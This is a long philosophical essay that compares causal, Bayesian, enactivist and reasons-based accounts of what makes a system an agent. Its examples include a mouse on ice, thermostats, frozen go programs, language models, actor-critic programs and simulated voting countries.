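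Kenton and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. In a model that includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. If we leave out the blueprint instead, the thermometer becomes the decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.

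The shifting goals are not very worrying, because people's reasons also depend on how we describe what they are doing, as with the woman pumping poisoned water. Treating a thermometer as a decision is odder, but the variable stands for somebody's choice of which thermometer to make, and the model no longer includes that person.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure with two parts. In Algorithm 1, the experimenter starts with a list of object-level and mechanism variables and the results of intervening on them. She takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under any setting of the remaining variables, she draws an edge. For example, she holds *q* at 0.9 and changes *p* from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse switches from right to left, so she draws an edge from *p* to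 the policy. She then applies the two conditions to each edge between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. If there are no terminal edges, the algorithm finds no agents. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from *q* to the policy, so the algorithm finds one agent, with decision *D* and utility *U*, and classes the mouse's position as a chance variable.

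The procedure could be very laborious. In an online discussion of the paper, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but for each pair the experimenter may have to try every combination of values for the remaining variables. If ten other variables can each take two values, there are 1,024 combinations. Kenton and colleagues think the procedure is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

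### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold.

1. *Separate goals.* Suppose we connect each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group must then contain at least one decision and one utility, and must consist of all the decisions and utilities of one agent and nobody else's.
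2. *Optimal play.* However the experimenter changes the mechanisms, every agent makes every decision so as to maximise its expected utility, given the other agents' policies.
3. *Consistent tie-breaking.* If several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference.
4. *No other terminal edges.* Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
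5. *Unlimited interventions.* The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and can set a variable with no causes to any constant value.

The mouse example illustrates the proof. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make the mouse always end up on the side it chooses and put the cheese always on the right. An optimal mouse then goes right. If she permanently moves the cheese to the left, the mouse goes left, so there must be an edge from the mechanism of *U* to the mouse's policy. If she makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, moving the cheese no longer changes which policies are best, so the mouse has no reason to switch and the edge is terminal. When many variables lie between a decision and a utility, the experimenter makes each one copy the one before it, and the same argument applies.

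The proof needs the assumption about tie-breaking. Without it, a mouse on perfectly random ice might switch sides each time somebody moved the cheese, although switching achieves nothing. Its policy would then respond to the location of the cheese even when its choice had no effects, so the edge would fail condition 2 and the procedure would not identify the mouse as an agent.

Optimal play is a very demanding assumption. If *p* and *q* are both 0.51, choosing right finds the cheese 50.02 percent of the time and choosing left 49.98 percent. An optimal mouse always chooses right, but a mouse would need millions of trials to learn from experience that right is better. The assumption also requires the agent to be aware of every change the experimenter makes, since it could not reliably choose the best response to a change it did not know about.

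Suppose we know the best policy for every mixture of local changes to the variables in a decision problem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under two assumptions, we can almost always use these policies to work out the whole causal structure and all the probabilities behind the utility.

We can do something similar with the mouse. Suppose the ice behaves normally in a fraction *m* of trials, and in the rest it always carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose. The mouse cannot tell in advance which kind of trial it is in. It ends up where it chose with probability 0.75*m*, so an optimal mouse that knows the cheese is usually on the right will choose right once *m* exceeds two thirds. If we see the mouse switch at that point, we can calculate that normal ice takes it where it chose with probability 0.5 ÷ ⅔ = 0.75. If an agent responded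 optimally to every change, we could therefore work out from its choices how its world works, including the exact probabilities.

No animal meets this standard, but Kenton and colleagues say the procedure will still identify a decision under much weaker conditions. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best, in a way the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, however, the procedure may also mislabel other variables as decisions. A real experiment with a mouse would have to rely on this weaker claim.

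Of the five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues are most concerned about the assumption that agents have separate goals, because it excludes some cases they would like to cover. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it can learn about only by watching her. The human and the robot have the same utility, so terminal edges connect all their decisions, and the procedure counts the two as one agent.

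The assumption also fails if an agent's choice does not affect its own utility. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Ben's payoff, while Ben's choice affects Ann's. Ann could improve her payoff by promising to treat Ben well if he treats her well, which would influence his policy. But the theorem does not allow for this strategy, because it assumes that agents take each other's policies as given. The procedure therefore labels Ann's choice as a matter of chance. This is awkward, since making promises and threats is among the more sophisticated things agents do. Kenton and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

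To show that the procedure finds every decision, Kenton and colleagues need the argument about rigging the world so that the agent switches. They rely on the fourth assumption, that terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions, to show that the procedure never mistakes anything else for a decision. But the procedure identifies a decision by finding a terminal edge that points to a variable's mechanism, and the proof gives no argument that only an agent could produce such an edge.

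### Why mechanisms stop being independent

Researchers who study causal models often assume that mechanisms are *independent*, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one provides no information about the others. This assumption is reasonable for much of nature. The usual example is altitude and air temperature. Some countries have more high ground than others, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere.

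Agents violate both parts of this principle. When we change the ice or the usual location of the cheese, we change the mouse's policy too. If we know that the ice usually takes the mouse where it wants to go and that the mouse's policy is to go right, we can infer that the cheese is usually on the right. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about games, where each player's policy may depend on the rules and on the other players' policies. Methods that assume that mechanisms are independent may therefore give wrong results for data produced by people, or by AI systems during training.

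The dial on the wall shows that not every violation reveals an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a more important case, in which some researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would not try to change people's opinions. Its designers would reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, rather than for actual clicks. On the ordinary causal diagram, changing a user's opinions would not increase the system's reward.

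But the designers might train the click predictor on past users, whose opinions had already changed in response to what they saw. How people react to recommendations would then affect the predictor, and the predictor would affect the system's policy. The system would adapt to how it changes people's opinions, as if it were trying to change them. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the designers train the predictor this way, and only the edges between mechanisms differ. The predictor is not an agent, because the mechanism behind its predictions would respond to past users' behaviour even if the predictions had no effects.

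### A proof about detection

The theorem assumes a situation that already contains agents, in the sense of decision-makers who maximise expected utility, and shows that a certain procedure will find them. It doesn't show that being an agent *consists in* adapting to changes in the effects of one's actions. Similarly, proving that a blood test detects every pregnancy and never gives a false alarm would not show that being pregnant consists in having a certain hormone in one's blood. Kenton and colleagues also propose adaptation as a definition of agency, a contribution they call "more philosophical". Someone who thinks that agency requires consciousness or beliefs could accept every step of the proof and reject the definition.

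The original paper's abstract presented an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The journal version's abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, separate defining an agent from detecting one. They define an agent, relative to a utility function, as a mechanism variable that always responds rationally given that function. By this definition, even a doorstop is an agent if its utility is the same whatever happens. They therefore pick out *non-trivial* agents, which behave differently in at least two situations. They treat the earlier paper's assumptions as conditions under which we can identify who the agents are and what they care about. They also say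 that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to agency in the philosophical sense.

Jørgensen and colleagues also change the treatment of utilities, making each one a function of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles in the world, instead of another variable in the diagram. They do this because logic rather than causation can connect separate utility variables. If one person wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible, no experimenter could change one person's utility while holding the other's fixed.

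A more basic difficulty is deciding which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the earlier paper for leaving this undefined. In their example, a mouse observes which side the cheese is on and goes there. We can describe this with ordinary variables alone, with the cheese's location as one cause of the mouse's movement, or we can describe essentially the same causal structure with mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the second description. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, when being an agent seems to be a matter of degree.

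Ryan Carey, who has worked on similar causal models, made a related objection when Kenton and colleagues posted a summary of their paper online. To apply the criterion to a physical system, we must first know what counts as its policy, and Carey doubted that this question always has a right answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method depends on how we divide up the variables, but replied that repeated trials provide a natural way to do it. The object-level variables take new values in every trial, and the mechanisms govern them across trials.

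This reply partly answers MacDermott and colleagues. If the cheese moves from day to day and the mouse finds it by smell, the cheese's location is an ordinary variable, and the mouse's policy is to follow the smell. We can then put the smell on the wrong side for a few weeks and see whether that policy adapts.

The reply works less well for people. Another reader of Kenton and colleagues' summary pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others who know this will take it into account. Someone who slips once on an icy path may walk on the grass from then on, so there is no long run of trials in which her policy stays the same while only the object-level variables change. Everitt granted in the same discussion that nobody can yet run an algorithm to list all the agents in a real environment. He thought the experiment was valuable mainly because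 somebody could run it in principle, which gives claims about agents a definite meaning.

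## Which systems the causal criterion counts as agents

We can apply the causal criterion to simple cases without running an experiment, by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects and it could find this out. Kenton and colleagues start with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and water would have flowed round it, so the rock is not an agent.

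People are the clearest agents, because they usually change what they do when they learn that its consequences have changed.

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room instead, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. So the thermostat isn't an agent either. Its response to the temperature is its policy, and the criterion requires the policy itself to change. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

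The causal criterion applies to AI systems in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its policy so that it collects more of them. When training ends, developers often freeze the policy. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the criterion counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. For example, a frozen program that has learned to play the board game go, where the player who controls more territory wins, responds to every move its opponent makes. But if we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the program would go on trying to surround territory.

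### Whether the creation process can carry the agency

Considering the creation process lets us distinguish the thermostat, which somebody designed to suit its heater, from the rock, which fits the pipe by accident. We would miss this difference if we looked only at how the two objects behave now. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to look at how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

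It is still odd to call the designers and their thermostat together an agent. Suppose a plumber searches a heap of rocks for one that will block a pipe. She would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. But we would normally call the plumber the agent and the rock her tool, and we can say the same about the designers and their thermostat.

This answer does not apply when nobody chose the policy. Dretske's moths dive when they hear a bat because their genes wired them to. If diving had made moths easier to catch, natural selection would have produced moths that did something else. So a moth together with its evolutionary history passes the test, but the moth alone fails if its wiring is really fixed. Most people would say the reverse, that the moth does something and natural selection is not an agent. Training a go program is more like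 natural selection than the plumber, since the developers choose the rewards but not the moves.

The causal criterion also gives a strange result when a policy is frozen. If the developers stop training at midnight, the program may play the same moves a minute before and a minute after, but the criterion counts it as an agent only before midnight.

We can avoid most of this trouble by asking separately why a system's policy suits a goal and whether the system can still change that policy. A thermostat's policy suits its goal because its designers made it that way, and the thermostat cannot change it. A person's policies may owe a lot to her upbringing, but she can still change many of them. We need to answer the first question to know what a program was built to achieve, and both questions to predict what it will do when circumstances change.

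### A frozen model that is told what has changed

The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to large language models. Even if their parameters stay fixed after training, they can change what they do when someone tells them that the consequences of their actions have changed. Suppose a frozen model is steering a simulated robot, and a message informs it that the left and right controls have been swapped. The model starts pressing left to move the robot right. It is unclear whether this counts as a change in its policy.

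If a system's policy is the complete rule that assigns an output to every possible text, the system has not adapted when it responds to new information in a message, because the rule already specified its output after that message. But we could also describe a person by a complete rule that determines what she does next from everything she has ever seen and heard. Telling her that the lift is broken would give that rule another input without changing it. On this reading of "policy", nobody who merely learns something new would count as adapting.

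So we need a narrower reading, and Tom Everitt's suggestion about repeated trials provides one. Suppose the robot tries to cross a room fifty times before the message and fifty times after it. The way the model chooses controls across each run of attempts is a policy, and the message changed it. On this reading, the frozen model passes the test for any change it can learn about and respond to. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably particular models respond. The Go program still fails, because it has no way to detect that the rules have changed.

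Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list, also meets the causal criterion. If we tell it that the controls are swapped, it will find a sensible continuation in the list and press the other button. The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list, so someone might say that the agency lies in the machine's creation. They would then have to explain why a language model is different, since training prepared its responses too. The natural answer is that the machine needs a separate entry for every situation, while a model can respond sensibly to messages unlike any in its training. This difference is real, but it concerns how the system works inside and is not part of the causal criterion.

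### Describing a system as an agent or as a device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask instead which kind of description best predicts what a system does. To describe it as a *device*, we give a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. To describe it as an *agent*, we give a goal and assume that the system usually does whatever serves that goal best. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions we consider, and *M*<sub>g</sub> the same average over the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *M*<sub>g</sub> ÷ (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

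Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach.

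In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Its movement looked like a device's until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals partway. The researchers accept that the result therefore depends on which descriptions the observer thinks of, and they call the probability subjective.

They also treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A falling stone is a device, because a goal of reaching the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. Their example of an agent is a part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, that picks strong moves without looking ahead. To describe it as a device, we would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win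 at go.

This contradicts the causal criterion, and the disagreement is substantive. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would lose badly, and Orseau and colleagues could say only that it still wants to win under the old rules. We might say the same of a person, but only if they had not heard about the new rules.

Kenton and colleagues objected that the measure cannot deal with very simple choices and that it may count a lucky fit as agency. We can test the first objection by applying the formulas from the maze to the mouse on the ice. Suppose the mouse goes right *T* times in a row. A device goes right with a fixed but unknown probability, and an agent takes the better option with a fixed but unknown reliability. If every value of that probability and that reliability is equally likely, the mouse's behaviour has a probability of 1/(*T* + 1)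 under both descriptions. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, however long we watch.

But suppose we change the ice after ten trials so that it usually reverses the mouse's choice, and the mouse, knowing this, goes right ten times and then left ten times. It has made the better choice all 20 times. If the mouse is an agent, the probability of this is 1/21. A device that can see the ice needs a separate probability for each kind of ice, so the probability of the same behaviour is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The chance that the mouse is an agent rises to 121/142, or about 85 percent. The objection therefore applies to merely watching the mouse, but not to using Bayes' rule on the results of an experiment.

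A better example than the rock for the other objection is a go network whose weights somebody set by rolling dice, and which by luck played superbly. The measure would class the rock as a device, because "it stays where it is" is a shorter description than any goal, but it would class the network as an agent. By the causal criterion the network is not an agent, even if we include the dice, because they would have fallen the same way if the rules of go had been different. This is a fair objection to the measure as a definition of agency, but it matters much less in practice, since nobody will ever come across such a network.

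### Agents that maintain themselves

Enactivism offers a rival approach, which explains minds by starting from how living things maintain themselves. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require three things of an agent. It must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual. It must actively regulate its exchanges with those surroundings, which they call *interactional asymmetry*. It must do so according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail.

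They show that each condition is needed by describing systems that fail it. A gas in a container is not an individual, since only the container holds it together. A kitten keeping warm against its mother is an individual, and warmth is good for it by its own standards, but its mother produces the warmth. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm of hers. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, powers its own movement and keeps itself going by feeding.

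Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent can meet the second condition without supplying the energy for what it does. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, but it steers by small movements of its wings. Similarly, a diver falls from a cliff in much the same way as someone who slipped, but the diver brought about the fall by jumping. Both the bird and the diver change the conditions under which outside forces act on them.

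Robots usually fail the first condition, because a designer or an observer decides what counts as part of the robot and what it is for. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer. The observer is also an agent, so we would need a second observer to explain what makes the first an individual, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must have identities that don't depend on observers, but not that every agent must. A robot might still act within boundaries that an engineer set.

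Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the conditions do not mention being alive, and argues that enactivism, unlike theories based on intention, can show that groups and some combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros have applied the three conditions to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, as a living cell does by constantly taking in matter and energy.

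It is less clear whether bacteria meet the causal criterion. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical regardless of what the chemical does to it resembles the thermostat. But Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. It might stop pursuing a chemical that no longer fed it, which would be some reason to count it as an agent.

The table compares the three approaches. Several entries are inferences from the definitions, because the papers do not discuss every case.

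| System | Adapts if its actions have different effects? | Better described as an agent or a device? | Maintains itself by its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that fits a pipe | no | device | no |
| Thermostat | no | about equal | no |
| Thermostat with its designers | yes | agent | only the designers do |
| Go policy frozen after training | no | agent | no |
| Training process | yes | agent, if more reward is its goal | no |
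| Frozen language model told of a change | yes, if it responds to the change | agent, if a goal predicts its choices best | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | only if it would stop when this no longer fed it | depends on the descriptions compared | yes |
| Human | yes | agent | yes |

The approaches agree about rocks and people. They disagree most about the frozen go policy, which pursues a goal very effectively but can't change how it plays or benefit from winning. Someone who wants to predict its next move should treat it as an agent, whether or not it meets the criteria in the other two columns.

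### Goals that fit any behaviour

We can always find some goal that a system serves perfectly. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The easiest goal to find is one that every outcome satisfies equally. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have known for decades that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does.

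This is why Jørgensen and colleagues require a *non-trivial* agent to behave differently in at least two situations. This requirement rules out the doorstop, but not the dial that displays how likely the cheese is to be on the right. The dial's reading varies, and given a constant utility no reading is better than any other, so the dial counts as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

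We could also require that in at least one situation the system would have done worse at its goal by keeping its old policy. This rules out constant utilities. But we could still assign the dial the goal of showing the right number, and it would do worse at that if it never moved. Kenton and colleagues exclude the dial by cutting off its effects, and Jørgensen and colleagues need some test of this kind in addition to their own condition.

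### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example shows that whether their procedure labels something a decision or a goal depends on what else the modeller includes. Abel and colleagues think that agency in general depends on such choices. They adopt the main conditions from *Defining Agency*, treating adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what counts as seriously pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a *reference frame*. They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

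Their point about adaptation is directly relevant to frozen models. If a policy assigns one action to each input, we can call it adaptive because its output changes when its input does, or fixed because the same input always produces the same output. The two answers about the language model and its swapped controls came from the choice between these descriptions.

Abel and colleagues are right that we need a frame, but their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is much less convincing. The speed of a train depends on a frame too, and once we have chosen the ground, it is a fact that the train is travelling at 80 miles an hour. Likewise, once we have chosen the variables, it is a fact whether the mouse switches sides. Some frames are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise using variables that we know how to measure and change, whose values cover every possibility, and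 for which no value of one logically rules out a value of another. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour. They have not yet worked out which principles of choice are defensible, but if any are, the choice is not arbitrary.

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the claim about boundaries in particular, because they think a cell marks its own boundary whether or not anyone is looking. We still have to choose between a liver cell and the person whose liver it is, since both maintain themselves, but this is no objection to their view because we are only choosing which one to discuss. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries may differ from the other conditions in this respect, but say their argument does not depend on boundaries alone.

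### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail we include in the causal model. Many reinforcement learning programs have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose such a program can press one of two buttons. The left button opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and the right button with probability 0.8. A reward arrives with probability 0.9 if the hatch is open and 0.2 if it is closed.

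Training scores the critic on how accurately it predicts reward. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for the left button and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the right. Training scores the actor on the critic's rating of the actor's choice, so the actor presses the right button.

Neither the actor nor the critic is trying to get the reward. The critic scores just as well when rewards are low, provided it predicts them correctly. The actor chooses a button using only the critic's ratings. If we swap the two buttons' effects but keep the ratings the same, the actor will still press the right-hand button. If we let the critic adapt, it will rate the left-hand button higher and the actor will press that instead. The program as a whole behaves exactly like a single agent that wants the reward.

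Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. They discuss the example because one could easily draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent. The usual analysis of such a diagram implies that the program has no incentive to influence the hatch or the reward, which is plainly wrong. The mistake would be serious if the program were influencing people's opinions instead of a hatch. Kenton and colleagues add that a simpler diagram, with one agent that wants the reward, is also accurate.

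Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the earlier paper gave no argument for this, and supply one using *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. We first say which variables in the detailed model each simple variable stands for, and which changes to one model correspond to which changes to the other. We then make a change in the detailed model, work out the result and translate it into the simple model's terms. If the simple model is faithful, translating the change first and working out the result in the simple model gives the same answer.

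In this case, the simple model keeps the action, the hatch and the reward, but replaces the actor and the critic with the rule "press the button that is more likely to bring a reward". Both models predict that the program will press right with the original buttons and left with the swapped ones. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models make the same prediction whatever the probabilities are.

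The two models give the same predictions only for changes that the simple one can represent. If somebody tampers with the critic so that it overrates the left button, the program will press left and collect less reward. We can't predict this from the simple model, because it has no critic. The simple model also holds only once the critic has learned to predict accurately. So the one-agent description is right for a trained program that nobody has interfered with, but we need the two-agent description to predict what happens when one part goes wrong. We can use both without deciding how many agents there really are.

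A shared goal is not enough to turn two agents into one. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. If each instead chooses on the assumption that the other will follow, both choose 1, and we can treat them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure doesn't distinguish these cases, because it always counts agents with the same utility as one agent.

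Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, combining parts that never adapt to anything into a single variable cannot produce a non-trivial agent. The simple model must preserve all the information about that variable's direct causes, and we must be able to produce every change in the simple model by some change in the detailed one. Under these conditions, describing a pile of rocks as a whole doesn't make it an agent.

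Jørgensen and colleagues then tested whether whole countries behave like single agents, in a simulation with 1,000 citizens in five countries. The citizens of each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the resulting pollution by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes in preferences.

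Whether treating countries as agents improved predictions depended on the voting system. Under one system, payments gave citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country chose the level of pollution with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 95 percent under this system and by 89 percent when the median vote decided. When each country picked a citizen at random and let that person decide, the predictions were 9 percent worse than the baseline.

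Such a country may still act very much like an agent in any one vote, because it does what one person wants. But a different person may decide the next vote, so no single utility function can predict what the country will do across votes.

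## Whether adapting to consequences is acting for a reason

The mouse goes right when the cheese is usually on the right, and it would go left if the cheese moved. It is natural to say that the cheese is its reason for going right. Kenton and colleagues use the word in this way, calling the objectives that an agent's decisions optimise the reasons that move it. For Davidson, a reason is a desire together with a belief, and someone acts for that reason only if the pair causes her action. The mouse may have such a pair, but the procedure would find the same goal even if the mouse did not.

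### A policy and a single act

The standard theory is about single events, such as one movement of a hand, whereas the causal criterion is about policies. Davidson's nervous climber is therefore an agent by the causal criterion, since he usually changes what he does when the consequences change. But the criterion does not establish that loosening his hold was not an action, because people are still agents while they do things that are not actions, such as sneezing or tripping.

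The criterion gives the wrong answer if we apply it to the climber's hands alone. His hands meet it because he would have held on if letting go had been useless.

A harder test works better. Suppose the climber knows that the rope runs through a clutch, which releases it when he squeezes and locks it when he opens his hands. A murderer would squeeze. The nervous climber would be just as upset to realise that he could drop the other man, so his hands would loosen and lock the rope. His hands respond to whether he could drop the man, but not to how he could do it. The one-sentence version of the criterion requires only that the policy would change, whereas the theorem assumes that agents always choose what is best for them, which excludes the climber's hands. The definition needs a weaker requirement of the same kind, perhaps that the changes usually serve the goal.

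This brings the criterion closer to the sensitivity conditions of Peacocke, Bishop and Smith, but the two still test different things. We test sensitivity by varying what the movement must be to carry out the intention, for example by making the rope stickier. We apply the causal criterion by varying what the action would achieve and asking whether the agent would still choose it. The frozen go program fits its moves precisely to its opponent's, but it would keep surrounding territory even if doing so now lost the game. Conversely, a man with badly damaged nerves may stop trying to clench his fist as soon as clenching it no longer benefits him, although he has very little control over the fist.

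### When something would have blocked the adaptation

In Frankfurt's example, Black would have forced Jones to kill Smith but never needed to. Similarly, suppose a scientist puts an implant in the mouse's brain that will keep it going to the right if it ever starts to learn to go elsewhere. The cheese stays on the right, so the implant does nothing, but the mouse would no longer adapt if the cheese moved. Taken literally, the criterion implies that an idle implant has stopped the mouse from being an agent, which is absurd.

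Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this result if the implant is one of the variables. The experimenter draws an edge if the policy responds under at least one setting of the other variables, and the mouse does respond when the implant is off. But this rule is too permissive in other cases. If a model of the frozen Go program includes a switch that turns training back on, the program would adapt to new rules with the switch on. The procedure would therefore label its moves as decisions, even though Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent.

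We can get both cases right by holding other things fixed as they actually are, as we did with Suzy and Billy. The mouse adapts if the implant stays idle, but the program does not adapt if training stays off. This still requires us to treat the implant as separate from the mouse. If we count it as part of how the mouse selects its actions, we face the same problem that Fischer and Ravizza had in describing Jones's mechanism.

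### Learning and what it is for

Dretske's structuring causes look a lot like mechanism variables. The light coming on and the rat pressing the bar are object-level events, while the connection in the rat's brain that makes it press is part of a mechanism. The connection formed because pressing brought food, and an edge from the mechanism for food to the rat's policy represents this. But the edge doesn't represent what Dretske thought most important, that an internal state came to control the paw because it indicated the light. The mouse on the ice need not observe anything before it chooses, so it may have no such state. We can therefore use the criterion to work out what a behaviour is for without learning what any internal state is about.

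Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the kind of learning Dretske describes is not enough for agency. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned by guessing labels and adjusting its connections to make the correct labels more likely. Some of its internal states came to indicate pandas, and because they did, they came to cause the output "panda". This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal.

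Butlin himself thinks that agents must learn to produce outputs for the sake of what those outputs make possible later. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, estimates the total reward that will follow each action. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose moving left earns 5 points at once, while moving right earns nothing but leads to a place where jumping earns 10, and the game then ends. At first, moving left looks better. But as the estimate for jumping approaches 10, the estimate for moving right approaches 9 (with a discount factor of 0.9), and the program learns to move right. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answers don't affect which image it sees next.

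The table applies the three accounts to four systems. The results for the causal criterion, and the result of applying Dretske's account to the slot machines, are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Causal criterion | Dretske's conditions | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier after training | no | yes | no |
| Program learning which slot machine pays best | yes | no | no |
| Atari program after training has stopped | no | yes | yes |
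| Network trained to copy the Atari program's moves | no | yes | no |

Butlin excludes the slot-machine program because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. This is hard to accept, because a gambler who tries several machines and settles on the best one chooses it for what it pays, and it seems irrelevant that each pull leaves the machines as they were. Butlin's verdict on the frozen Atari program is more plausible. If the developers stop training at midnight, the program moves right at 12:01 for the same reason as at 11:59, namely that moving right led to high scores during training. The drawback is that two networks can make identical moves while only one of them acts. Butlin accepts both this and the conclusion that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

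Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. Reinforcement learning over long tasks removes this obstacle, since each output then affects the model's later inputs.

### An elaboration of the intentional stance, or a rival

Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read either as an alternative to Dennett's intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. The mouse example makes it look like an elaboration. Someone who predicts the mouse's behaviour by supposing that it wants cheese will expect it to go left when the cheese moves, and the experiment tests whether it does.

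The frozen go program is a problem for this reading. Dennett could say that the program wants to surround territory, and this would predict its moves both before and after a change in the rules. The intentional stance therefore works on a system that fails the criterion, which also requires that the effects of a system's actions influence its policy. Whether they do is a causal fact, regardless of whether knowing it helps anyone predict the system. Dennett thought that the patterns we detect from the intentional stance are objective too, so the disagreement is mainly about which objective facts matter.

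The intentional stance does handle ignorance better. If somebody secretly moves the cheese, we predict that the mouse will still go right because it believes the cheese is there. The criterion doesn't mention beliefs, so Kenton and colleagues have to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent be aware of the change.

### Being aware of the change

A person who is aware, in the ordinary sense, that the path has become icy has a belief about the path. If the criterion requires this kind of awareness, only systems with states that are about something can meet it. The criterion would then presuppose intentionality, so it could not explain agency without appealing to intentionality.

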